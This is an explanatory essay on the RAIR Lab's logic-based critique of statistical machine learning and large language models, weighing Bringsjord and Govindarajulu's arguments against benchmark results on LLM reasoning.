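# The RAIR Lab's Case Against Statistical Machine Learning and Large Language Models

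## The lab, its logic-based programme and the views it opposes

The Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab is a research group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in Troy, New York. Its members build artificial intelligence using formal logic. Their programs store statements in an exact artificial language and draw conclusions from them by explicit rules, an approach that people in the field call logicist. Most AI now in use comes from statistical machine learning, in which engineers adjust a system's numerical parameters until its outputs fit example data. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known product of that method. Selmer Bringsjord, who directs the lab, and his long-time collaborator Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu think statistical machine learning is the wrong foundation for machines that have to learn, reason or act ethically.

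Bringsjord came to AI from philosophy, with a first degree from the University of Pennsylvania and a doctorate from Brown, according to ExpertFile. He is now a professor of computer science and cognitive science. RPI's profile page, *Selmer Bringsjord*, credits him with over 270 refereed papers and lists his fields as logic-based AI, the philosophical foundations of AI and cognitive science, and robot ethics. Govindarajulu completed his doctorate in computer science with the lab in 2013 and stayed for a time as a postdoctoral researcher. Some of the people involved also know the rival technology from their own work. According to RAIR Lab's *Current Members*, Govindarajulu is now a machine learning engineer at Meta, and Daniel Obolensky, a roboticist currently at the lab, has LLMs among his research interests.

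The pair's joint work includes the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on artificial intelligence, a proposed measure of machine consciousness, and many papers on automated reasoning and robot ethics. The RAIR Lab's *Publication List* covers this work up to 2022.

### Validity, proof and theorem provers

Take a deduction of three lines:

1. Every ship in the harbour has a pilot aboard.
2. The *Aurora* is a ship in the harbour.
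3. Therefore the *Aurora* has a pilot aboard.

The reasoning is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. It is still valid if some ship in the harbour has no pilot, though line 3 may then be false. Swapping lines 2 and 3, to infer that the *Aurora* is in the harbour because it has a pilot, would make the reasoning invalid, since a ship with a pilot aboard may be out at sea.

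A formal logic consists of a language with an exact grammar and a set of rules that operate on the form of sentences, whatever the sentences are about. First-order logic is the standard one for describing objects and their properties. If H(x) means "x is a ship in the harbour", P(x) means "x has a pilot aboard" and *a* stands for the *Aurora*, the premises become ∀x(H(x) → P(x)) and H(a), and the conclusion becomes P(a). A formal proof includes a step that the English version skips. The rule for "every" turns the first premise into H(a) → P(a), and the rule called modus ponens then derives P(a) from that line and H(a). A machine can check both steps without any information about ships.

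Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A theorem prover is a program that searches for a formal proof of a given statement, and for hard statements the search may never end. A proof checker only verifies a finished proof, line by line. *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning* (2026) lists Lean, Coq and Isabelle/HOL among the modern systems in this field, along with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines machine learning with formal proving. A proof that passes the checker is equally good whether a neural network or a logician wrote it, which matters a good deal for the lab's case.

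### Logics for minds

First-order logic handles facts about the world well but handles what people think about those facts rather badly. Suppose that the harbour master is also the town's chess champion. If the harbour master is ill, then so is the chess champion. But Ann can know that the harbour master is ill without knowing that the chess champion is ill, since she may not know that they are the same person. A logic that always allows one description of a person to replace another would wrongly let us infer that she knows both. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Strength Factors*, draw this contrast between their own systems and ordinary first-order logic, which takes no account of other agents' states of mind.

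Their answer is the cognitive calculus, a kind of formal logic with operators for belief, knowledge, intention and obligation, and rules for reasoning with them. The lab's main example is the deontic cognitive event calculus ("deontic" refers to what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden). As Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced*, the calculus keeps all the rules of first-order logic, adds rules for the mental operators, and includes a standard formalism for events and their effects over time. Lab members have used calculi of this family to automate the false-belief task, a psychological test in which a child must predict that someone who did not see an object move will look for it in the old place.

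A demonstration with three robots illustrates the method. On its page about moral reasoning, the RAIR Lab describes giving two robots a "dumbing" pill, which makes them unable to speak, and the third a placebo. All three are given the rules, but none is told which pill it got. When asked, the third robot says that it doesn't know. It then detects that it has spoken and deduces that it got the placebo. Its reasoning is a short valid argument plus one observation about itself. The lab presents this as passing a test of self-consciousness, but the robot's achievement is a correct inference about itself, and Bringsjord does not believe that his robots feel anything.

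The lab wants everything a machine does to work this way. In their January 2024 paper, *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, Bringsjord and his co-authors say that every action of their artificial agents results from inferences that a program has formally verified. They contrast this with Galactica, a language model for scientists that produced papers with invented references. They propose tying every assertion a machine makes to an argument that people and programs can check.

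A proof shows that an action follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. Closing this gap is one of the paper's aims. If Alice reports a blue cube on the table and Bob, beside her, reports an orange sphere, deduction alone cannot settle which of them to believe. For such cases the lab built a second program, ShadowAdjudicator, which weighs competing arguments by how likely their parts are and can withdraw a conclusion when new information comes in. The verified reasoning then supports a conclusion about what is likely, which may still be wrong about what is on the table.

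The lab mostly avoids probability theory for this and grades beliefs on its own scale of likelihood values. Its criticism extends beyond neural networks to Bayesian work, which represents beliefs as probabilities and revises them on new evidence. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017) calls the formal languages underlying that work "painfully inexpressive" compared with cognitive calculi.

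### How training works, and why it proves nothing

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the total. Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* describes deep learning, the version with many layers of units, as a statistical technique that uses simplified "neurons" to approximate patterns in large collections of data. Training starts from more or less random weights. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output falls from the desired one, and works out by calculus how a small change in each weight would alter that error. Then it nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. With θ for all the weights together, L for the error and η for a small step size, the rule is

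θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

and the program applies it an enormous number of times.

For an LLM the examples are text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the error is

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

which is small when the network gave high probability to the tokens that really followed. Developers usually then train the model further on examples of good answers, on human ratings and on problems whose solutions a program can check. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the essentials in a phrase: LLMs work by predicting the next word. That is right about the output and the first stage of training. It leaves open what goes on inside a network that predicts well, and some researchers have found evidence of internal models of the world.

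This procedure doesn't prove anything about what the system will do next. Suppose the training examples are the squares of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both n² and n² + n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3) fit them perfectly, because the extra term is zero at all four points. At n = 4, however, the first function gives 16 and the second gives 40. Both have a training error of zero, so that measure gives no basis for choosing between them. Adding more examples only moves the point where functions that fit them all may diverge.

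Networks often do well on new inputs, and statistical theory can sometimes explain why. But its results typically have the form "errors will probably be rare, if new inputs resemble the old ones". A guarantee in the logician's sense has the form "for every input, the output meets this specification". To get one, somebody has to analyse the finished network separately, using formal verification, which means proving that a system, as described in a mathematical model, meets a stated specification. This is very hard for an LLM, because the network has billions of weights and nobody has an exact specification of "truthful" or "harmless" to verify it against.

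### "Shallow AI" and "real AI"

Bringsjord ranks the two traditions more bluntly in *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, a Mind Matters News interview posted in December 2022 but recorded about 2021, before ChatGPT. He divides the field into "shallow AI" and "real AI". Shallow AI covers any transition from input to output that has a trace of intelligence, even at the level of an insect. Real AI matches or exceeds what people do when they use their intellect. He considers machine learning shallow and expects it to reach a dead end. He says it produces a black box that approximates a desired function, such as one that returns 1 if a photograph contains a cat and 0 if it doesn't.

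He supported this with examples of what machines could not do. One was turning a single sentence at once into a coherent 500-word story without plagiarising. Another was answering an arithmetic question: if Ryan has three apples and Jonathan has five, how many more would bring the total to the seventh prime number, and why? (The answer is nine, because the seventh prime is 17.) Current LLMs do both, so Bringsjord's examples failed as forecasts. *Language and Thought* (2025) credits LLMs with "original, cogent essays on almost any topic" and calls them the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across domains.

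He also has two deeper reasons. He says people have consciousness, cognition and creativity, whereas a machine only moves symbols around and feels nothing. He also thinks some human thought is beyond any algorithm, because mathematicians reason about infinite structures and an algorithm is finite. The second reason looks weak as he states it there, since a finite text can describe an infinite structure, and proof checkers routinely verify theorems about infinite sets. The point about consciousness is harder to test, and it fits awkwardly with his own definition of real AI, which requires a machine to match human intellectual performance but not to feel anything. Bringsjord expects no machine to meet that standard. According to a 2024 speaker biography, Global Outlook's *Selmer Bringsfjord*, he claims to have deduced that the human mind will forever be superior to computing machines, which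 would include logicist machines such as his own.

### Military funding and Motalen

The lab has financial interests in this dispute. According to RPI, Bringsjord has led or co-led research awards worth more than $27 million. His sponsors include the US Office of Naval Research, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The best-known award is a 2014 Defense Department grant for work on moral competence in robots. The Tufts HRI Lab lists the grant as shared among Tufts, Brown, RPI, Georgetown and Yale, and Naval Technology put its total value at $7.5 million. RPI worked on the higher-level reasoning, for which the lab uses its ethical logics.

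Motalen, a company based in Troy, sells logic software, including HyperSlate, a program in which users build proofs with help from automated reasoners. It owns a patent by Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2022), *Artificial intelligence platform for auto-generating reasoning problems and assessing solutions*, which covers software that sets logic problems and marks the answers. The company's work overlaps closely with the lab's research and Bringsjord's teaching. RAIR Lab's *No Fog* (2023), a page on the lab's website, lists HyperSlate among the lab's own theorem provers, and Bringsjord's homepage, RPI's *Selmer Bringsjord*, advertises a spring 2026 logic course taught with "patented AI technology".

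The overlap is plainest in a set of slides from October 2023. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2023) presented *Identifying & Rectifying Defective and Deceptive "Reasoning" from LLMs* at a meeting for prospective contractors of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The third author, Alexander Bringsjord, is also an inventor on the patent. The three reported that the platform had about 2,200 users and 70,000 proofs or arguments, warned that LLMs are "dangerous assistants" for intelligence analysts, and offered logic software as the remedy. This is a reason for more care where the evidence is a set of failures chosen by the people selling the remedy, though it doesn't count against a deduction that anybody can check.

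### Three claims and three kinds of opponent

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu make three main claims. In 2018, with Shreya Banerjee and John Hummel, they argued that machine learning is not learning, because a trained system does not grasp and prove things as a student of mathematics must. The thesis of the 2023 slides is that LLMs cannot reason validly. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also argue that people can trust machines to act ethically only if formal logic and proof govern what the machines do.

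Critics of LLMs often conflate the claims that the models make mistakes, that their answers come with no guarantee, and that they understand nothing. Each claim needs different evidence. Counting errors settles the first, and the count can fall from one year to the next. But fewer errors don't amount to a guarantee, because a system that has answered a million questions correctly may still get the next one wrong. Even a system with a perfect proof for every answer might understand none of them, and Bringsjord holds roughly this view of his own robots.

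The lab's opponents hold different views. Connectionists think intelligence can arise in networks of simple units that learn their connections, so they see no need to write the rules of logic in by hand. Other researchers care less about what a system is made of and judge it by measured performance. For instance, *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) reports large gains on true-or-false logic questions across leading models from 2023, 2024 and 2025. *Foundations of Large Language Models* offers a definition that supports this approach. If reasoning just means breaking a problem down, applying logical rules and reaching a correct conclusion, then it doesn't matter that the ability came from training.

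A third group wants to combine learned and logical parts. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, would leave pattern recognition to neural networks and have classical AI help with planning and reasoning. The computer scientist Henry Kautz, in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), thinks that an LLM with access to theorem provers and planners already combines the two in a basic way. The lab is closer to this group than its rhetoric suggests, since the 2023 slides also propose a hybrid. But Kautz gives the language model a theorem prover to use as a tool, while Bringsjord and Govindarajulu want logic software to have final authority to correct or reject the model's reasoning.

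## The argument that machine learning is not learning

In *Do Machine-Learning Machines Learn?* (2018), Bringsjord, Govindarajulu, Shreya Banerjee and the cognitive scientist John Hummel argue that machine-learning machines do not learn. The paper appeared in Müller's collection of conference papers, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017*. They use mathematics as their test case because schools have long had an established way to test whether a student has learned a function. Their functions assign one natural number to each natural number, as the factorial n! = 1 × 2 × … × n does. They hold that every mathematical model of machine learning reduces to functions of this kind. This claim is more plausible because computers store images and sentences as numbers.

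### Three conditions and a proof by cases

An agent has really learned a function f, according to the four, only if it

1. understands the formal definition of f,
2. can produce f(x) for every natural number x, and
3. can prove that those values are correct.

These conditions are necessary, but the authors don't claim they are sufficient. Because "understands" is hard to define precisely, they replace the first condition with a version that a teacher can test by asking questions about the definition and demanding proofs of the answers.

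In their example, a student comes home and tells a parent that she has learned the factorial. The parent asks whether n! is always greater than n + (n + 1), and if not, whether it is greater from some point on. It isn't always greater, because 3! is 6 and 3 + 4 is 7. It is greater from n = 4 on, because 4! is 24 and 4 + 5 is 9, and each further step multiplies the left side by at least five but adds only two to the right. This proof by mathematical induction covers infinitely many numbers that the student has never checked, which no table of factorials could do.

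The authors then define machine learning. A neural network receives finite batches of number pairs, each labeled to show whether it belongs to f. The network has "machine-learned" f if, in the long run, it gives the right value for any number it receives, with only finitely many errors. Real networks fall short of this standard, but the definition doesn't limit the number of errors or provide a way to tell when the last one has occurred, so a network could meet it and still get the next factorial wrong.

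The argument is a reductio, meaning it derives a contradiction from the view it opposes. Suppose such a network has really learned some function f. Either no computer program can compute f, or some program can.

- **No program can compute f.** The authors' example is the Busy Beaver function. It considers every Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that has n states and eventually halts, and gives the longest row of 1s that any of them writes. A network running on a computer can't produce all the values of such a function, so condition 2 fails.
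- **Some program can compute f.** The factorial is an example. The network returns numbers, but it cannot state the definition or prove anything from it, so conditions 1 and 3 fail.

The supposition is false in both cases, but the argument depends on the second. The authors introduce the first case by assuming that people can compute things no Turing machine can, which is a highly disputed view. The conclusion about the network doesn't need that assumption, because no program can compute the Busy Beaver function, whether or not people can.

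The four say that the same method disposes of other kinds of machine learning, including Bayesian learning. You take the mathematical definition of the method, look for the three conditions in it, and conclude that it isn't real learning if they are missing. In the earlier example, n² and its rival formula fit the four known squares equally well, so for a Bayesian learner

P(n² | data) / P(rival | data) = P(n²) / P(rival).

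The data fit the competing formulas equally well, so a learner that prefers n² must have started with a preference, probably for shorter formulas. Relying on that preference is a sensible way to guess, but it doesn't prove that n² is correct.

The method has a gap, however, because a definition of learning that doesn't require proofs doesn't rule them out either. If the Bayesian learner's hypotheses are computer programs, for instance, it may end up with an explicit program for the factorial, which would partly satisfy condition 1. Showing that machine learning can never produce real learning would require showing that no system trained on data can state definitions and prove theorems. Checking that textbook definitions of machine learning don't mention proofs doesn't establish this.

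### What a proof adds to correct values

In a footnote, the authors ask which machine that has learned the function 4x − 5 could prove that the function approaches 7 as x approaches 3, an exercise they take from a calculus textbook.

A network that fits the function well returns about 6.6 for x = 2.9, 6.96 for x = 2.99 and 7.004 for x = 3.001, which suggests a limit of 7 at x = 3. But a second function could equal 4x − 5 everywhere except within a millionth of 3, where it equals 4x − 4. It would have the same values at those three points, but its limit at x = 3 would be 8.

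To prove the limit, one has to show that for every margin ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that

if 0 < |x − 3| < δ, then |(4x − 5) − 7| < ε.

The expression on the right simplifies:

|(4x − 5) − 7| = |4x − 12| = 4|x − 3|.

So we choose δ = ε/4. If x is less than δ away from 3, then 4|x − 3| is less than ε, which completes the proof. For a margin of 0.01, x has to be within 0.0025 of 3. The same argument works for every other margin, but it would fail for the second function because the simplification doesn't hold close to 3.

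So a proof adds something that correct values can't. But this proof is about the formula, so a network trained on samples of 4x − 5 would still need its own verification.

### Does the definition do all the work?

The argument depends mostly on its definition of "real learning." If real learning includes proving things, a system that only returns numbers does not qualify, and no experiment is needed to show this. The definition itself still needs a justification.

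The authors appeal to tradition. They say that mathematics teachers have expected proofs since Euclid, and that a young field shouldn't overturn what people have meant for millennia by learning a function without a strong separate argument. But ordinary usage doesn't seem to support this. Most people learn long multiplication at school and can multiply numbers they have never seen before. Very few could prove that the procedure works, but nobody concludes that they never learned to multiply, so proof looks like a requirement for a higher level of mastery.

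In *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?*, Kodelja (2019) reaches a similar view from the philosophy of education. "Real learning" can mean learning that actually exists, or it can mean the highest form of human learning. A machine may learn in the first sense without learning in the second, as animals do. Kodelja cites the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition, under which a program learns from experience if its measured performance on some class of tasks improves with that experience. A checkers program that wins more games after practising against itself has learned in this sense, whether or not it understands checkers.

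Kodelja thinks the four are denying only that machines learn in the highest sense, which is a charitable reading. The four admit that "learning" has many meanings, but in the acknowledgements to their chapter in Müller's volume, Bringsjord and Hummel affirm that statistical machine learning "simply doesn't enable machines to actually learn, period". The four also consider the objection that a toad can learn, though it surely can't learn the factorial function. They agree, but reply that machine learning's own definition would let a toad-level AI learn the factorial function, which they find absurd. This is less absurd under Mitchell's definition, which requires the system to perform better, not to understand arithmetic.

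Kim and Kang (2024), in *A Theory of Machine Learning*, propose a definition between these two. A machine learns a function when, after processing data, it computes the function correctly most of the time and is itself assured of being right, so being right by luck is not enough. On this definition a machine could learn the factorial without proving anything. Yet Kim and Kang also argue that a machine whose estimates are certain to converge on the true probabilities may not have learned them, because it may have no assurance that it is right. They therefore agree with the lab that convergence is too weak a standard, though they require assurance rather than proof. However, it is about as unclear what would make a machine "self-assured" as what would make it understand.

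### Finite agents and models that write proofs

Nobody can literally meet condition 2, because the factorial of 10¹⁰⁰ has more digits to write down than the observable universe has atoms. The authors therefore assume unlimited resources, which is fair, but machines should then get the same allowance. It wouldn't help a fixed-size network that answers in a single step, because such a network has only finitely many possible outputs. But with unlimited time and memory, a network that can write down intermediate results, or write and run a short program, could produce every factorial, just as the student could.

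A system that writes proofs is a bigger problem for the argument. The network in the second case takes in numbers and returns numbers. An LLM is also trained on inputs and outputs, but its outputs are text, which can contain definitions and proofs. Training fits the LLM to a function from a passage to probabilities for the next token, and the LLM can't usefully define that function or prove its values correct. The factorial is a different function, which the LLM picks up from the text. Current models can define it, write a program for it and prove the parent's theorem about it, and they have proved much harder theorems. The premise that machine learning precludes even a correct definition and easy proofs was reasonable for the networks the authors described, but it is false for these models.

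The authors could correctly answer that training provides no proof that a model has learned anything, and that a model that proves one theorem may fail to prove the next. But education provides no proof about a student's brain either, and the parent in the example judges by the answers. A model that gives the right answers and proofs passes the test that the authors chose as their substitute for understanding.

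They could still insist on understanding itself, which they deliberately left out in 2018. They said then that they didn't need John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which Bringsjord defends and which is supposed to show that computers understand nothing, but they do need it against a model that writes proofs.

### Learning ex nihilo

The lab also has its own account of how a machine should learn. In *Learning Ex Nihilo*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2020) describe learning "from nothing", by which they mean reasoning from a few observations and prior knowledge. Their example is Robert, a guest at a formal dinner given by strangers. He sees small bubbles in his glass and the words "Louis Roederer" on the bottle, and hears the waiter call the drink an aperitif. He works out that he is drinking expensive Champagne, and infers from the house and the service that his hosts expect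 him to think they are wealthy. He reaches both conclusions without a large dataset and with almost no instruction.

The agent repeatedly picks something to find out, turns it into a question, searches for a proof or argument that answers it, and adds the answer to its knowledge. The lab automates the search with a program called ShadowReasoner, which replaces each statement about somebody's beliefs with a plain symbol and passes the problem to an ordinary first-order theorem prover. This keeps the prover from swapping one description for another inside a belief, which was the mistake in the harbour master example. If the prover fails, ShadowReasoner applies the rules for belief to derive more premises and tries again, until it finds a proof or can derive nothing new.

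In the lab's simulation of the dinner, the program took about 0.1 milliseconds to prove that Robert has the aperitif, and about 0.9 seconds to prove a set of conclusions that included "Robert believes that his host believes that Robert believes that his host is wealthy". But the researchers wrote the premises by hand. One premise, that anyone who displays wealth is wealthy, is false, and the paper grants that the hosts may not be rich. The program found valid proofs from these premises, but it didn't learn to recognise Champagne or a rich household.

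One objection is that this is reasoning and not learning. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that any process that gives an agent new knowledge should count as learning, and they define knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier raised a famous problem for that definition in 1963. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own one, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, yet it seems wrong to say that he knows it. Bringsjord and colleagues answer that he does know it, but only weakly, on a scale from 1 (more likely than not) to 6 (certain). This keeps the definition but counts a lucky truth as knowledge, which the example of Kim and Kang's broken clock was meant to exclude.

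It also sets a much lower standard. Real learning of a function required proof, but here an argument that makes the conclusion likely is enough. A reliable image classifier still doesn't qualify, because it can't express a justification for its answers, but there is a stronger case for an LLM that writes out a good argument. The 2020 paper concedes that statistical machine learning can be seen as producing "knowing-how", the kind of knowledge involved in playing the piano. If so, networks acquire knowledge of a sort, and the lab's reply about reasoning suggests that acquiring it is learning.

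### Arguments from principle

Bringsjord has other arguments that would apply to any computer, however well it performed. In the Chinese Room, Searle imagines himself in a room, following a rule book to answer messages in Chinese, which he doesn't know. His replies are so good that the Chinese speakers outside think somebody in the room understands them. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands none of the messages, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese. Bringsjord told Mind Matters News that Searle "just nailed it", and added that understanding also requires consciousness.

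If the argument works, it applies equally to theorem provers. They apply rules to the form of sentences without regard to meaning, as Searle does in the room. ShadowReasoner would understand the factorial no better than a neural network does, so it couldn't really learn the function either. The argument would also threaten learning ex nihilo, which requires the agent to believe its conclusions. The lab could reply that its belief operator only represents beliefs and that the program has none, but then a lack of understanding would be no reason to prefer theorem provers to neural networks.

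Bringsjord believes that some human thought is beyond any algorithm, but he rejects the best-known argument for this view, which the physicist Roger Penrose based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of a certain kind can neither prove nor refute some statements about arithmetic. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see past such limits and are therefore not machines. Bringsjord accepts the conclusion but thinks the reasoning is poor, because the theorem depends on technical assumptions, such as finite formulas and a mechanical test for what counts as an axiom, and does not directly concern minds. He prefers his own arguments, but the 2018 paper introduces one of them only as a "purported proof".

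His third argument is against the singularity, the idea that machines will build smarter machines, which will build smarter ones still. He says this is mathematically impossible because a machine at one level of computing power cannot create a machine at a higher level. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* uses a similar hierarchy, in which machines at a lower level can't learn some functions that higher ones can. The argument has a sound point behind it, since a Turing machine that designs another could in principle simulate it, and so the pair can't compute anything that Turing machines can't.

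But an early chess program and a current LLM are in the same class in this sense, and the difference between them is enormous. Bringsjord says that within a class only speed can improve. That overlooks better algorithms, and in the same interview he says that finding the right process is harder than running it fast. The argument also depends on the previous one. Unless human minds are already above the level of Turing machines, a machine doesn't have to reach a higher class to match or surpass them. If human minds are above that level, theorem provers are below them too, like all other programs.

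William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Buffalo, takes the opposite side. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) drafted the "yes" half of a proposed debate book, with Bringsjord to write the "no" half. Rapaport says that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking isn't computable. Everyone in the field accepts such a proof for Turing's halting problem, which shows that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. No argument that part of thinking isn't computable is as widely accepted. This doesn't show that thinking is computable, and experts can be slow to accept a good proof, but it is a strong reply to anyone who says that the question has already been settled mathematically.

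In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) applies the same view to LLMs. He doesn't trust their answers and thinks AI has only partly succeeded as a science of thinking, but he sees no scientific reason why it must fail. He also cites Turing's remark that examiners use oral examinations to find out whether somebody really understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". The parent who asks about factorials is giving a small oral examination. Phenomenal consciousness, or what it feels like to have an experience, is the one possible exception to Rapaport's optimism. Bringsjord thinks understanding requires it, so no result in a mathematics examination would convince him that a machine understands.

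## Whether language models can reason validly

In October 2023 the lab took its case to the US intelligence agencies. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was seven months old. In their slides for the research agency IARPA, Bringsjord and colleagues argued:

1. Today's LLMs can't reason validly.
2. Intelligence analysis requires valid reasoning.
3. Therefore today's LLMs can't be good intelligence analysts, and they are dangerous assistants to human ones.

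Only half of this conclusion follows. Something that can't reason validly can't do a job that requires it, but it may still be a harmless assistant. Concluding that the models are dangerous requires another premise, that people find their bad reasoning convincing. The slides come close to this premise later, in a warning that adversaries could use LLMs to write persuasive but invalid arguments. The second premise is also too strong if "valid" means deductively valid, since analysts often have to settle for conclusions that are merely likely. The lab built ShadowAdjudicator for such cases.

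As a remedy, the lab proposes software that corrects or rejects an LLM's reasoning while the analyst works. In its example, a machine M has two parts and shouldn't be in region X. The region has two ports, and the parts apparently arrive through them in months 4 and 6. The presenters ask an LLM whether M is now in X, then solve the problem correctly in HyperSlate. The logic is easy once somebody has written the premises, but an analyst would have to find out whether either part has left again and decide whether two unassembled parts count as a machine, because a theorem prover can't settle those points.

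### Invented words and unnamed theorems

One slide shows a test of GPT-4 that uses a sentence with several invented words. In it, the speaker's best friend has a "floozerbak" that makes a better "bejeeker" than anyone else's, and the speaker thinks it uses a secret ingredient besides "lazerall" and "sinifer". The question is whether two different agents make bejeekers that the speaker considers singularly good, for reasons beyond those two ingredients. The answer is no, because two bejeekers can't each be better than all the others. You can see this without knowing what a bejeeker is, just as a machine can check the harbour deduction without knowing about ships.

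The slide contrasts two ways of representing the sentence. A logical formula makes its structure explicit: there is an x who is the speaker's best friend, x's floozerbak makes some z, and so on. An LLM receives a list of numbers, one for each token. This contrast shows less than it seems to, because whether a system reasons validly depends on what it does with the numbers. The list keeps the words in order, so it contains everything that a human reader gets, and a computer also stores a theorem prover's formulas as numbers.

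Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, explain that the software can split a word such as "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", so it can process words that nobody has used before. The network then adjusts its representation of each piece to the context. For example, its representation of "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Keller and Eisenmann also review evidence that LLMs contain circuits for multi-step symbolic reasoning, although nobody programmed them in. No answer GPT-4 gave to the single question about the bejeekers could show that such a system is unable to reason.

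The slides also claim that GPT-4's failures were "totally predictable" from "a host of hard-won theorems" and from half a century of knowledge that deep reasoning is inscrutable to neural networks. This passage doesn't name any of the theorems, and the second reason restates the conclusion more than it supports it.

Two months earlier, Konstantine Arkoudas, a former co-author of Bringsjord's, had considered the obvious candidate, the undecidability of first-order logic. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas 2023) points out that no algorithm can decide, for every set of premises and every conclusion in first-order logic, whether the conclusion follows. So no LLM can solve every reasoning problem, but neither can any theorem prover, including the lab's. Humans don't have a perfect record either. A system could still do well on the problems people care about, and existing programs do well on many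 kinds of problem that are very hard in the worst case. Arkoudas thought it implausible that an LLM-based system would reason as well as an average engineer, but he declined to rule it out in advance and wanted people to test one system at a time.

### From GPT-4 to the reasoning models

Arkoudas's own test used 21 simple problems. He made up most of them and altered the others, such as Wason's selection task, a well-known card puzzle, so that GPT-4 couldn't recall the answers from its training data. He examined its explanations as well as its answers, and reported that it solved none of the problems. In reply to the objection that humans make mistakes too, he distinguished GPT-4's errors from the slips that a tired person makes and then corrects. If a person made GPT-4's errors consistently under repeated questioning, he would conclude that the person lacked basic concepts such as entailment.

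This is good evidence that GPT-4 was unreliable in 2023. But 21 hand-picked problems can't support his verdict that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning", and results from the same year count against it. In December 2023 McGinness and Baumgartner tested GPT-4 on 300 logic problems generated by a program called PrOntoQA. Each problem lists facts and rules, some of them irrelevant or false in the real world, and asks whether a statement is true. The problems took one to three steps of reasoning, and guessing would get about half right. GPT-4 got 83% right when simply asked for the answer, usually replying with just "true" or "false", and 98.7% when the prompt showed it how to work backwards from the question. It could evidently do short deductions, though it followed the requested order in fewer than half of its correct answers.

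Progress then seemed to stop for about one generation of models. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, compared models from December 2023 and August 2024 and attributed almost all the improvement to step-by-step reasoning that developers had built into training or hidden prompts. Their next study, a few months later, included models trained to reason at length before answering. Without special prompting, o3 scored 96.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.7%, and nearly all of their correct answers included every step the deduction needed.

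The same study supports the lab's remedy. McGinness and Baumgartner had three small LLMs translate the problems into a standard form and gave the result to Z3, a logic solver. The combination scored between 98.3% and 100%, using a fraction of the computing power of the large open models. In one version, Z3 tested both the statement and its negation. If it gave the same result for both, the translation had to be wrong, and the LLM tried again. However, PrOntoQA's formulaic sentences are easy to translate.

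### Right answers and valid steps

A model can answer a true-or-false question correctly for bad reasons. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2025) introduced ProofGrid, a test that avoids this problem. Models write formal proofs, check them and fill gaps in them, and a program marks the results. The problems use bare symbols, so knowing facts about the world doesn't help.

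Arkoudas and Batzoglou's (2026) extended version, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, covers 24 models released from late 2024 onwards. Some of its proof-writing results are below. A dash means that they didn't test the model.

| Model | Basic (400 problems) | Harder (300) | Hilbert-style (200) | Hard Hilbert-style (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 1% | 2% | – |
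| GPT-5 | 92% | 37% | 14% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 44% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 53% | 39% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 72% | 71% | 12% |

The harder problems include colouring a network with three colours and fitting pigeons into too few holes. Their contradictions appear only when you combine many statements. A proof step may cite at most five earlier statements, because OpenAI's models had tried to cite all the premises at once and state the conclusion. Hilbert-style proofs allow only three axiom patterns and modus ponens. Even "if A, then not not A" is awkward to prove this way, and only two of ten leading models proved it.

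These scores come from a lenient marking program that overlooks small slips, such as missing a bracket or confusing the left and right halves of an "and" statement. On the basic problems, strict marking lowers scores by 19 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's score falls from 99% to 93%. Lenient marking is a fair way to measure reasoning ability, but the strict scores are closer to what the lab demands, because a proof with a slip isn't a formal proof.

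Some of the errors are serious. In one proof GPT-5 inferred A from "A or not B" and "not B". If A and B are both false, both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the step is invalid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took the individual steps out of the proofs for the harder problems and asked the same models whether each conclusion followed. The models often rejected steps that they had written themselves. If f is the share of a model's proofs that contain at least one such step, its stability score is

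S = 1 − log(1 + 5f) / log 6,

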